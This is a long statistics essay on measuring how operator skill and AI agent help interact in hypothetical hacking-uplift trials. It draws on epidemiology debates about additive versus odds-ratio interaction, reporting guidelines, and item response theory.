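| 20 | +15 points (about −20 to +50) | 0.74 (0.05 to 10) |
| 200 | +15 points (+4 to +26) | 0.74 (0.32 to 1.70) |

In the smaller trial, neither analyst can draw a useful conclusion about interaction. In the larger one, the first analyst reports synergy because the interval excludes zero. The second analyst's interval for the odds-ratio interaction runs from a third to 1.7. Because it includes 1, that analyst reports no detectable interaction, which is a weaker claim than saying there is none. Neither analyst has made a mistake, but they disagree about whether the trial found an interaction.

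The two formulas also give very different weight to the reference arm. In the smaller trial, that arm's single success contributes 1.00 of the 1.81 under the second square root. On the additive scale, the entire reference arm contributes about 7% of the variance. Small changes in the count show how much this matters:

| Break-ins in 20 reference attempts | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
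|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 points | 0 |
| 1 | +15 points | 0.74 |
| 2 | +20 points | 1.56 |

One more lucky break-in by an unskilled person would have turned the second analyst's negative interaction into a positive one.

The normal approximation behind both intervals is rough with counts this small. A common alternative is *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and measuring how much the estimate varies. It does not help much here, because about 36% of these samples would contain no success in the reference arm, leaving RERI undefined. Even in Thompson and Zhao's large dataset, where the reference group had about six deaths, the bootstrap interval for a RERI of 38.7 ran from 15.9 to 132.6.

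Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. Twenty attempts by five operators usually carry less information than one attempt by each of twenty operators, so these intervals would be too narrow. Yu and colleagues paired participants by experience and randomised within each pair, so an analysis of their trial should also account for the pairs.

### An arm with nobody attacking

Taken literally, the reference arm has no operator and no agent. Nobody attacks, so no trial is needed to show that p00 is zero. Someone might use such an arm to supply the p00 missing from Yu and colleagues' study.

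On the internal network, 3 of 20 unassisted and 13 of 20 assisted participants obtained a finding. Suppose that the model, run alone 20 times instead of once, had succeeded in 6. Additive interaction is then 65 − 15 − 30 + 0 = +20 points. The separate risk ratios and odds ratios, however, all require division by zero. Odds-ratio interaction can be rearranged into a single fraction,

(odds of the team × odds of the reference arm) / (odds of the operator × odds of the agent)

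but as the reference odds shrink to zero, so does the whole fraction. The result would be the same if the team had succeeded in 2 attempts of 20 or in 19. A measure of teamwork that ignores the team's performance isn't measuring teamwork.

Software often gets round a zero by adding 0.5 to every cell of the table, successes and failures alike. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* describes this *continuity correction* as common practice. Here it gives the following results, with 20 attempts in each of the other arms throughout:

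| Runs in the empty arm | Odds-ratio interaction after adding 0.5 | 95% interval | Additive interaction, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.02 to 13 | +20 points |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.002 to 1.3 | +20 points |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.88 | +20 points |

The correction adds half a break-in to the empty arm, which gives a success rate of 2.4% in 20 runs but only 0.25% in 200. The estimate therefore depends on how many runs the researchers do with no attacker. By 300 runs the interval lies wholly below 1, and the researchers could report a statistically significant negative interaction without observing any more attacks.

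Other corrections have the same weakness. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (2021) describes one for two-arm comparisons that adds an amount proportional to each arm's size. For an arm with no successes, the corrected success rate is 1 / (N + 2), where N is the number of attempts in both arms, so the rate still falls as researchers add unsuccessful attempts.

Continuity corrections are meant for what *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* (2025) calls "sampling zeros", which are cells that happen to be empty in a particular sample, typically because it is small or the outcome is rare. For example, an unskilled person who would succeed in 10% of attempts has about a one-in-eight chance of failing 20 times in a row. The true rate is above zero, and a correction is a crude guess at it. The additive formula also needs care here, since it treats an observed rate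 of zero as if it were known exactly. A correction doesn't suit the arm with no attacker, because that arm has no unknown rate to estimate.

Opinions of the correction vary even for sampling zeros. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* (2026), an analysis of side-effect reports for two cancer drugs, found that adding 0.5 left 76 of 79 interaction classifications unchanged. Switching from a multiplicative to an additive model mattered for several conditions. Sepsis, for example, was reported more often than the additive model predicted, but no more often than the multiplicative model predicted. By contrast, Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, object to software that adds 0.5 by default when combining medical studies with a method that does not need it. They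 cite a finding that this biased odds ratios by 25% or more in about 30% of cases, and they call the procedure "frankly *incorrect*".

One of three better ways to deal with the empty arm is to put something in it that sometimes works, such as an automated scanner. In the example above, a single scanner success in 20 runs would change the odds-ratio interaction from 0 to 1.29, though with a very wide interval. The other arms should also have the scanner. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of removing the scanner with the effect of adding the operator or agent. On a hard target, the scanner may never succeed either, which brings back a zero, though one that was measured rather than built into the design.

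Researchers can also drop the fourth arm and use a comparison that needs only three. The best-member comparison compares the team's 65% success rate with the agent's 30%, a gain of 35 percentage points with an interval of about 6 to 64. A comparison with independent action also needs only three arms. Both are cheap and easy to explain, but neither can replace the odds-ratio interaction, because they compare the team with different expected results.

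The remaining option is to make the operator's skill the second factor, as in the running example. Every arm then includes a person, and all of the measures are defined as long as each arm has some successes and some failures. The trial now measures what a skilled human adds compared with an unskilled one, rather than what a human adds to an agent. This is probably the right comparison for judging whether an agent helps experts more than novices. However, unless the researchers assign skill at random, the result is only effect modification.

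### Why odds ratios change when targets are pooled

Hacking trials usually include targets of varying difficulty, which complicates odds ratios even when every arm faces the same mix. Suppose an agent multiplies the odds of success by 6 on every target, and half the targets are easy and half are hard.

| Targets | Without agent | With agent | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 85.7% | 6 | 35.7 points |
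| Hard | 5% | 24% | 6 | 19 points |
| Pooled | 27.5% | 54.9% | 3.2 | 27.4 points |

The pooled risk difference is the average of the two separate risk differences. The pooled odds ratio is 3.2, although the agent's odds ratio is 6 on each target.

This happens because pooling averages success rates, while the odds ratio works on log-odds. If we averaged log-odds instead, the rates would be 18.7% without the agent and 57.9% with it, and the odds ratio would still be 6. Averaging the success rates gives 27.5% and 54.9%, both closer to 50%, so the gap between them shrinks.

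Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if its value for a whole population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that risk differences and risk ratios are collapsible and odds ratios are not. In their invented drug trial, the odds ratio is 0.167 among women and 0.166 among everyone else, but 0.26 overall. This happens even in a perfectly balanced randomised trial. They stress that it isn't confounding, which would require the groups being compared to differ in some other way.

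*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that non-collapsibility moves an effect towards "no effect" but never past it, and that a large shift requires both a strong effect and large differences in risk between subgroups. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives a milder example, in which an odds ratio of 2.7 falls to 2.2 when the untreated risks are about 18% and 62%. Hacking trials with powerful agents and a wide range of targets are closer to the conditions that produce a large shift.

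Pooling easy and hard targets can, however, distort the direction of an interaction. Suppose that skill multiplies the odds of success by 10 on every target, the agent by 6 and the two together by 60, so that there is no odds-ratio interaction on either easy or hard targets. In the pooled results, the agent's odds ratio is 3.2 for unskilled operators and 4.0 for skilled ones, which gives a positive odds-ratio interaction of 1.26. A logistic regression that included target difficulty would correctly estimate no interaction, so the second analyst's conclusion could depend on whether the model included difficulty.

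The pooled additive interaction is −3 points, the average of +22 points for hard targets and −28 for easy ones. Because that average is near zero, it hides the interaction in each group. Easy and hard targets are worth reporting separately, whichever scale is used.

### What to report

Epidemiologists often report interactions incompletely. Knol and VanderWeele, in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, cite a survey of 225 studies in which 61% addressed interaction or effect modification, but only 11% gave the separate effects of both factors and their joint effect.

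To report an interaction, they recommend giving the effect in each arm relative to a single reference arm, the effect of each factor at both levels of the other, the interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales with confidence intervals and P values, and a list of the variables adjusted for. They also encourage researchers to give the number of successes and failures in each arm, and the absolute risks where the design allows. The larger version of the running example, with 200 attempts per arm, would look like this:

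| | Scanner | Agent | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unskilled operator** | 10 successes, 190 failures: 5% (reference) | 60 successes, 140 failures: 30%; +25 points (18 to 32) | +25 points (18 to 32) |
| **Skilled operator** | 40 successes, 160 failures: 20%; +15 points (9 to 21) | 120 successes, 80 failures: 60%; +55 points (48 to 62) | +40 points (31 to 49) |
| **Effect of skill** | +15 points (9 to 21) | +30 points (21 to 39) | |

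| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +15 points | +4 to +26 | 0.009 |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 to 1.01 | 0.055 |
| Odds ratio | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.70 | 0.47 |

Without a single reference arm for all the ratios, readers cannot work out even the sign of the additive interaction. Suppose readers know only that the agent multiplied the success rate by 6 for unskilled operators and by 3 for skilled ones. If unskilled operators started at 5%, they gained 25 points. Skilled operators gained more than that if they started at 20% (40 points), but less if they started at 10% (20 points).

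Knol and VanderWeele prefer risk ratios to odds ratios because odds ratios are not collapsible and can exaggerate interaction when the outcome is common. This advice is less decisive in a hacking trial, because risk ratios depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Readers can calculate either ratio from the counts.

Software for these calculations is now readily available. Stata's *reri* command calculates RERI after several kinds of regression, and the R package *interactionR* presents results in Knol and VanderWeele's format.

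A trial that randomises both skill and agent is a factorial trial, a design for which medicine has a reporting standard. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2023) modifies 16 of the 37 items on the general checklist for randomised trials, adds one, and calls for researchers to explain why they chose the design. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (2025) gives two common reasons: to evaluate several interventions in one study, or to find out whether they interact. Researchers running hacking trials should say which they intended, and preferably name their main scale before seeing the results. They should also describe what the reference arm could do, how many attempts each person made and how the targets were divided between easy and hard, because each can change the estimate.

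## The case for the additive scale

Researchers who name a main scale before a trial need a reason for choosing it. Epidemiologists who favour the additive scale give two. The practical reason, which is widely accepted, is that risk differences convert directly into numbers of cases, so they show where an intervention would prevent the most disease. The theoretical reason, which epidemiologists still debate, is that a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects suggests that the two causes work together.

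### The dispute around 1980

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, came across the problem around 1970 while looking for a thesis topic. Rothman (2004) recalls in *Interaction and evolution in epidemiology* that a 1965 paper on alcohol, tobacco and mouth cancer dealt with the overlap between drinkers and smokers but did not examine whether the two causes interact. In 1972 Rothman and Andrew Keller proposed measuring interaction as a departure from additivity. Rothman developed the idea in papers published in 1974 and 1976, where he treated the excess over additivity as a measure of synergy.

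In a statistics handbook for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), Breslow and Day (1980) call two effects independent if the relative risk from one exposure is the same with or without the other, which means that independent effects multiply. Their example used Rothman and Keller's data on mouth cancer. Across four levels of smoking, the relative risk rose from 1.0 to 4.2 after adjustment for alcohol. Multiplying one number for the level of smoking by another for the level of drinking predicted the cases in all 16 combinations about as well as sampling error allowed. The data that had helped to introduce additive interaction therefore showed no clear interaction in relative risks. Both readings were correct, because when the relative risks of two harmful exposures multiply, their joint effect is always more than additive.

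Breslow and Day allowed for exceptions to the multiplicative model. A later chapter of the IARC handbook mentions data on bladder cancer in Boston that seemed to fit an additive model better. They chose the scale based on the data, whereas Rothman fixed it in advance. Knol, Egger and colleagues (2009), in *When One Depends on the Other*, describe the choice of scale as a long-standing debate in epidemiology.

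In 1980 the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published two short papers on the question, one by Rothman, Sander Greenland and Alexander Walker and the other by Rodolfo Saracci. Pearce and Greenland (2022) review the exchange in *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence*. The two papers separated several meanings of interaction that earlier authors had run together:

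- **Statistical interaction** is the need for a product term in a regression.
- **Biologic interaction** is, in the words of Rothman and colleagues, "the interdependent operation of two or more causes to produce disease".
- **Interaction in public health and in individual decisions** concerns how many cases different choices would cause or prevent.

Saracci objected that additive and multiplicative models were both too simple to reflect the varied sequences of biological events that end in disease. In cancer, for example, smoking might act at an early stage and asbestos at a late one. Someone who smoked at 18 and worked with asbestos at 50 could then get lung cancer because of both, even though the two were never in the body together. Pearce and Greenland accept that many biological models can produce the same pattern of risks, but they would still call this person's case synergy, in the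 limited sense that it would not have happened without both exposures.

There was much less disagreement about public health. Saracci agreed with Rothman and colleagues that the relevant comparison is with additivity, provided that the costs of a decision are proportional to the number of cases. William Blot and Day had made the public-health argument for the additive scale in 1979, and Day also contributed to the handbook that defined independence by multiplication. These positions are consistent if the additive scale is for deciding what to do and the multiplicative scale is for describing data.

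The biological question was never settled. Later commentators doubted whether epidemiologists should use the term "biological interaction" at all. Under further assumptions, however, additive tests can detect mechanisms that require both causes.

### Whose asbestos to remove first

The practical argument is easiest to follow in the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol take from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues.

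| Risk of lung cancer | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| **Smoker** | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

The additive interaction is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = +0.0299, or 299 extra cases per 10,000 people. The risk-ratio interaction is 40.9 / (8.6 × 6.1) = 0.78, and the odds-ratio interaction is 0.80. Both ratios are below 1, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale.

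Suppose a city can afford to clear asbestos from the homes of 10,000 people, and that doing so returns their risk of lung cancer to that of people never exposed. If all 10,000 are smokers, the number of lung cancers falls from 450 to 95, so the city prevents 355. If they are all non-smokers, the number falls from 67 to 11, so it prevents 56. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that the city should start with the smokers.

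The additive interaction is the smokers' risk difference of 355 minus the non-smokers' 56, so its positive sign correctly puts the smokers first, without a separate look at baselines. A planner who ranked the groups by risk ratio would start with the non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and the smokers' risk by only 4.7. That order is wrong because the smokers' ratio applies to a baseline risk more than eight times as high.

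A campaign that got 10,000 people to avoid smoking would likewise prevent 383 cases if they were exposed to asbestos and 84 if they were not, a difference of 299 again. For exposed smokers, the separate benefits of removing asbestos (355) and smoking (383) add up to 738, although the two exposures together cause only 439 cases above the background risk. The sum counts the 299 interaction cases twice, because removing either exposure prevents them. Steenland and Thun also conclude, in a review of smoking and workplace carcinogens, that eliminating either exposure is particularly effective when the joint effect is more than additive.

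Researchers disagree about how asbestos and smoking combine in relative terms. The U.S. Surgeon General (1985) reported that heavily exposed insulation workers had about 5 times the risk of unexposed non-smokers if they did not smoke, and more than 50 times if they did, and said there was no better example of smoking interacting with a workplace hazard. Those multiples are close to the ones in the data that Thompson and Zhao reconstructed, in which a logistic regression found no interaction. But Liddell and Armstrong (2002), in *The combination of effects on lung cancer of cigarette smoking and exposure*, cite a review that rejected the multiplicative model and found that the relative risk from asbestos was about twice as high in non-smokers as in smokers.

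The city's decision hardly depends on who is right. Even if asbestos multiplied smokers' risk by only half the factor for non-smokers, clearing it would prevent about 194 cases per 10,000 smokers, compared with 56 per 10,000 non-smokers. The city would put non-smokers first only if asbestos multiplied smokers' risk by less than about 1.6.

VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with a hypothetical drug. It raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. A hospital with 100 doses could cure three more people in the first group or five more in the second, although the risk ratio is higher in the first (2.5 against 2.25).

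A ratio that doesn't vary between groups can also mislead. Oral contraceptives raise the risk of venous thrombosis (blood clots in the veins) by roughly the same factor in women with and without factor V Leiden, a mutation that promotes clotting. Women with the mutation start from a risk roughly seven times as high, so the same factor adds about seven times as many cases. A doctor who read "no interaction" might still tell a patient that the mutation makes no difference to the choice of contraceptive. VanderWeele and Knol call this kind of false reassurance dangerous.

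### Agreement on paper

By 2007 the practical argument had entered the main reporting guidance for observational studies, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. Its item on interactions uses the example of a study that defined interaction as a "departure from additivity of absolute effects". Thompson and Zhao quote the guidance as describing a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. The guidance also encourages researchers to translate relative risks into absolute risks over a meaningful period.

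Trials of treatments also tend to emphasize a measure that doesn't match their purpose. According to *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* (2016), doctors and policy makers mainly want to prevent as many deaths as possible, which means targeting the largest absolute reduction in risk. Yet most survival studies report a relative measure first and treat absolute effects as secondary.

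Epidemiologists rarely reported additive interaction in the 225 studies that Knol and colleagues surveyed. The survey covered 150 case-control and 75 cohort studies published in leading journals between 2001 and 2007.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Surveyed | 225 |
| Examined interaction | 138 |
| Gave enough information to interpret it on both scales | 15 |
| Mentioned the additive scale | 3 |
| Calculated an additive measure | 1 |

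The one exception, a study of bladder cancer in *The Lancet*, used the synergy index, which divides the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects. In the running example, it would be 55 / 40, or about 1.4. VanderWeele and Knol later described the result as one paper out of 75 from epidemiology journals, but the survey's count was one out of 225, and none of the 75 from epidemiology journals. All of these studies appeared before STROBE could have had much influence, so we can't tell from the survey whether the guidance changed anything.

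Convenience probably explains much of the preference for multiplicative measures, as it does the popularity of logistic regression. In case-control studies, researchers recruit people who already have a disease and compare them with people who don't, so they can estimate odds ratios but cannot calculate absolute risks without outside data. Hacking trials don't have this limitation, because researchers count every attempt and every success.

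Knol and colleagues also noticed that authors who find similar odds ratios in groups with very different baseline risks often overlook that this usually means a strong additive interaction. In the running example, a team success rate of 67% would make the agent's odds ratio the same for skilled and unskilled operators. A paper could truthfully report no interaction in odds ratios, and readers might not realise that the agent added 47 percentage points for skilled operators and 25 for unskilled ones.

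### Denying the agent to some operators

An AI developer that restricts access to an agent faces a version of the city's problem. Suppose that it can screen out only some of the people who would misuse the agent, and that anyone it refuses makes the same attempt with the scanner instead. The running example then gives:

| | Compromises per 100 attempts with the agent | With the scanner | Prevented by refusing access | Risk ratio |
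|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unskilled operators** | 30 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| **Skilled operators** | 60 | 20 | 40 | 3 |

Refusing skilled operators prevents 40 compromises per 100 attempts, and refusing unskilled operators prevents 25. The difference of 15 is the additive interaction. A developer who ranked the groups by risk ratio would refuse the unskilled operators first, and would let through 15 preventable compromises for every 100 attempts screened out.

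The comparison assumes equal numbers of attempts in each group, but unskilled operators may be far more numerous. If the developer has the staff to screen out only 100 attempts, it should still begin with skilled operators, just as the hospital with 100 doses should begin with the group that gains most per dose. If it must instead shut out a whole group, it should choose the group whose exclusion prevents more compromises in total. With 900 unskilled attempts and 100 skilled ones, shutting out the unskilled operators prevents 225 compromises and shutting out the skilled ones prevents 40. The two options prevent equal numbers of compromises when unskilled operators make 1.6 times as many attempts as skilled ones.

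Refusal may also work less well on skilled operators, who could be better at getting round the screening or finding another agent. If it stopped only half of them, it would prevent 20 compromises per 100 skilled attempts, fewer than the 25 for unskilled operators. The trial compares the agent with the scanner, so it doesn't measure how often refused operators end up using the scanner. It also counts every compromise as equally harmful, which is doubtful if skilled operators choose more valuable targets. These are reasons to weight the risk differences by numbers, effectiveness or harm, but not to use ratios instead.

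This argument has the advantage of requiring only effect modification, so the trial does not have to randomise skill. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial of a housing programme meant to reduce hospital admissions among homeless adults. If the programme worked better for people with part-time jobs, its managers could give those people priority even if employment was only a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a developer that decides only who gets the agent needs to know how much each group gains from it, but does not need to know whether skill itself or something associated with it causes the difference.

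The additive interaction also shows how much a trial with unskilled participants might understate the agent's effect for skilled operators. The gain in such a trial would be 15 points smaller than theirs. How regulators should use gains of this size depends on how they define their risk thresholds.

### Objections and replies

Additive interaction depends on the baseline. Suppose researchers repeat the invented trial on a better-defended system and every arm succeeds one-fifth as often, at rates of 1%, 4%, 6% and 12%. Additive interaction drops from 15 points to 3, while the risk-ratio interaction stays at 0.50. Someone who wants a stable description of how operators and agents combine may well see this dependence as a defect.

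This is the correct answer for the developer. On the better-defended system, refusing access prevents 8 compromises per 100 skilled attempts and 5 per 100 unskilled ones, so there is less to gain from targeting either group. However, the developer can't apply the 15-point figure to the new system. The first analyst's forecast for the cheaper agent also reused that figure, so it depends on the assumption that the figure would stay the same. For forecasts, evidence about which measure varies least between settings matters more than the argument from counting cases.

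Additive interaction also depends on the mix of targets. In the earlier example, it was +22 points on hard targets and −28 on easy ones. The average is −3 with an even mix and +7 with 70% hard targets, and the sign changes at about 56%. A research team could therefore find positive or negative synergy depending on the mix of targets it built.

Rothman and Greenland (2005) offer a general reply to this kind of complaint in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. The strength of any cause depends on how common its partner causes are in the population, so no study measures a fixed property of the cause. Flaws the agent can find are partner causes in this sense, and hard targets have fewer of them. Risk ratios also depend on the mix of targets. In the same example, the agent multiplies an unskilled operator's success rate by 4.8 on hard targets and by 1.7 on easy ones.

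Risk differences at least make it easy to adjust for the mix of targets. They average across targets, so anyone with separate results for easy and hard systems can recalculate the interaction for a different mix. However, the mix that real attackers face may be unknown.

Additive interaction is also limited because success rates can't exceed 100%. On the easier target discussed earlier, with rates of 50%, 80%, 80% and 95%, it was −15 points. No team could have made it positive, so it seems unfair to call that a failure of teamwork.

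Pearce and Greenland attribute such results to people who would fall ill from either of two exposures alone. The more of these people there are, the further the joint effect falls below the sum of the separate effects. In 1988, Greenland and Charles Poole classified this as a form of antagonism because once one cause has acted, the other can have no effect. On an easy target, many attempts would presumably succeed with either a skilled operator or an agent alone. This redundancy can make the interaction negative even if neither hinders the other.

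The developer needs to know where an agent's help is redundant. On the easy target, refusing access prevents only 15 compromises per 100 skilled attempts, because most skilled operators get in anyway, but 30 per 100 unskilled ones. The negative interaction correctly ranks unskilled operators as the higher priority for refusal, while the odds ratios, 4.75 for skilled operators and 4 for unskilled ones, would rank them lower. The ceiling therefore doesn't weaken the argument from targeting, but it does limit what the additive scale can be used for, because a negative interaction when success rates are near 100% is poor evidence about how well operators and agents cooperate.

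Low statistical power is a weaker objection to the additive scale. Pearce and Greenland note the complaint that studies of typical size cannot detect departures from additivity, but VanderWeele and Knol point out that additive tests are sometimes more powerful than multiplicative ones. In the version of the running example with 200 attempts per arm, only the additive interval clearly excluded "no interaction".

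The advice to use a meaningful period of time is harder to apply to hacking trials, because a real attacker may get several tries. With three independent attempts, the agent raises the chance of at least one break-in from 14% to 66% for an unskilled attacker and from 49% to 94% for a skilled one. Refusing access would then prevent about 51 compromises per 100 unskilled attackers and 45 per 100 skilled ones, so the developer should refuse the unskilled first, although it should refuse the skilled first if each attacker has only one attempt. The additive scale gives the right priority in both cases, but only if the developer knows how many attempts the attackers will have.

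## The case for the odds-ratio scale

Additive interaction changes with the difficulty of the targets and the number of attempts. That is acceptable for deciding whom to refuse, but awkward for measuring how well operators and agents work together. Under certain assumptions about how hacking works, odds ratios measure each partner's contribution separately from the target's difficulty.

### Skill minus difficulty

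Suppose that every attempt sets the attacker's skill against the target's difficulty, with some luck involved. The attempt succeeds if skill plus luck exceeds difficulty. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one but with heavier tails, the success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

which rearranges to

log-odds of success = skill − difficulty

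Under this model, help that adds a fixed amount of skill adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every target. In the table below, an attacker with a skill of 0 gets help that adds 2 units of skill.

| Target | Difficulty | Without help | With help | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4 | 1.04 | 7.4 |
| Middling | 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
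| Hard | 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The attacker got the same help on all three targets, but only the odds ratio is the same for each. In percentage points, the help seems to matter about eleven times as much on the medium-difficulty target as on either of the others, because the easy target left little to gain and even an improved attacker usually failed on the hard one.

In the running example, the skilled operator adds 1.56 units of skill to the reference arm and the agent adds 2.10, for a total of 3.66. The team gains only 3.35, so on this view the partners lost about 0.31 units by working together, perhaps because some of their skills overlap. The first analyst's 15 extra percentage points come from the shape of the curve. On the easier target discussed earlier, with rates of 50%, 80%, 80% and 95%, the operator and the agent add 1.39 units each and the team gains 2.94, slightly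 more than the sum. We couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether that was synergy, but if log-odds measure skill minus difficulty, it was a small amount of synergy.

This argument assumes that success depends on skill minus difficulty, and that the skills of two partners add up. The second assumption does not follow from the first, since two locksmiths working on one door may be hardly better than one.

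The shape of the luck distribution also matters. If luck is normal instead of logistic, the team's neutral success rate in the running example is 61%, not 67%, so the actual rate of 60% implies almost no interaction. Most of the second analyst's negative interaction therefore depends on how often attackers have extremely good or bad luck, which would be hard to measure in a trial of ordinary size.

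### Item response theory

Exam designers have used models of this kind, called *item response theory*, for decades. The method uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question, or "item". It can compare people who answered different questions because it adjusts for how hard those questions were. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. So on any given question, the difference between two people's log-odds equals the difference between their abilities, because the difficulty cancels.

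A common extension gives each question a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates able people from less able ones:

log-odds = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Two units of help multiply the odds of success by 2.7 on a target with a discrimination of 0.5 and by 55 on one with a discrimination of 2. The odds ratio is therefore constant across targets only if they discriminate about equally well. On any single target, though, the same discrimination applies to the operator's skill and the agent's, so if their skills add up, there is no interaction on the odds-ratio scale.

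Item response theory also addresses a problem that Loftus raised about memory experiments. With only four success rates and no crossover, there is always some scale on which the effects add. With hundreds of people and hundreds of questions, there is almost no freedom to choose the scale, because one curve has to produce the same gaps in ability on every question. A good fit to a large dataset is therefore evidence for the log-odds scale, and a four-arm trial cannot provide evidence of that kind.

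### People working with chatbots

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) applied the method to people working with AI. They reanalysed a public dataset in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone. They later answered nine more with help from a randomly assigned chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

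Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person and two difficulties for each question:

log-odds alone = solo ability − solo difficulty

log-odds with AI = collaborative ability − difficulty with AI

This model predicted held-out answers clearly better than one with a single ability per person. Solo ability and ability with AI correlated at only 0.34, or 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the rankings changed. Participants whose messages to the chatbot showed more awareness of what information it had and lacked did better with AI, but not reliably better alone.

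People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right on average, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with Llama raised a person's success rate by 16 percentage points and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. They call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone, so the gains include whatever the AI would have contributed anyway. Copying cannot explain all of the gains, because people also improved on questions that their chatbot could not solve by itself.

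Riedl and Weidmann conclude that this synergy is mostly additive in log-odds, which an epidemiologist would describe as little or no *multiplicative* interaction. They tested in three ways for a specific interaction, between individual people and individual questions.

One test allowed each person's boost from AI to differ between easy, medium and hard questions. This did not improve the model's predictions. To find out how large a difference they could have missed, Riedl and Weidmann simulated datasets with such differences built in, 200 for each size. They had an 80% chance of detecting the differences once the variance reached 16% of the variance in the boost itself, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 in log-odds. That is not tiny. A shift of 0.63 multiplies the odds by 1.9, and the invented team's entire shortfall is about half as large. (The 0.63 describes a spread across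 people and the shortfall is an average, so the comparison is only a rough guide to size.)

Another test allowed discrimination to vary between questions. It varied little, with a typical question about 26% above or below the middle value, and again the predictions did not reliably improve. This is the study's best evidence that a fixed gain in ability shifts the log-odds by a similar amount on different questions.

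In the remaining test, Riedl and Weidmann looked for variation in the answers beyond what their model and chance would produce, and found none. This test is weak because each person answered a given question with AI only once, and we can't tell from one right answer whether the person and the chatbot suited that question or got lucky. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot identify interactions at that level from such data.

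A larger limitation of all three tests is that they can't show whether the average boost from AI is the same on every question, which a constant odds ratio requires. The model gives every question a separate difficulty with AI, so it already allows AI to help more on some questions than on others. The tests can only show whether particular people gain unusually much on particular questions. The average boost apparently did differ between questions. People gained 1.40 in log-odds on questions that the chatbot could solve alone, which multiplies their odds by about 4, and 0.80 on the others, which multiplies them by 2.2.

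The boost also varied with solo ability. One unit of solo ability added 1.00 to the log-odds when people worked alone but only 0.46 when they worked with AI (95% interval 0.24 to 0.77). For two people one unit apart, this gives an odds-ratio interaction of e^(0.46 − 1.00), or 0.58. The study that found "additive" synergy also found a clear negative interaction between human skill and AI on the odds-ratio scale, where the skill-minus-difficulty argument suggests there should be none. Riedl and Weidmann describe the AI as a substitute for solo skill, and add that the most able people had limited room to improve on multiple-choice questions.

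They also examined a second dataset of 1,621 people, of whom 283 worked alone and 1,338 received fixed advice from an AI they could not converse with. On the three tasks, people with advice did 6 to 25 percentage points better than people alone when the advice was right, and 11 to 14 points worse when it was wrong. Accuracy fell on all 23 questions where the AI was wrong. Because the advice helped on some questions and hurt on others, its effect cannot be a fixed addition to skill on any scale.

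Unlike with a hacking target, someone with no idea how to answer a four-option question still has a 25% chance of success. With that floor, 2 units of help on a question 5 units too hard would raise the success rate from 25.5% to 28.6%, an odds ratio of 1.2 instead of 7.4. Riedl and Weidmann's main model has no such floor, so guessing may have distorted its estimates for the hardest questions. The chatbots are also a poor guide to current agents. Both date from 2024, and they answered questions in a chat window, whereas an agent in a hacking trial plans an intrusion and carries out the steps itself. I expect human skill to matter less with such an agent, but this dataset can't be used to test that.

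### Do ratios vary less from study to study?

Medical studies provide a broader test of the odds-ratio scale. If treatments often shift the log-odds by a fixed amount, odds ratios should vary less than risk differences across studies of the same treatment. Researchers who combine such studies in a meta-analysis routinely test for *heterogeneity*, which is variation in results beyond what chance would explain.

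VanderWeele and Knol cite three surveys of heterogeneity tests in meta-analyses. Engels and colleagues (2000) covered 125 meta-analyses and, with a P value cutoff of 0.10, found significant heterogeneity in 47% of them for risk differences and 35% for odds ratios. Sterne and Egger (2001) covered 78 and, with a cutoff of 0.05, found it in 35% for risk differences, 29% for odds ratios and 27% for risk ratios. Deeks and Altman (2003) covered 1,889 and also found risk differences the most heterogeneous.

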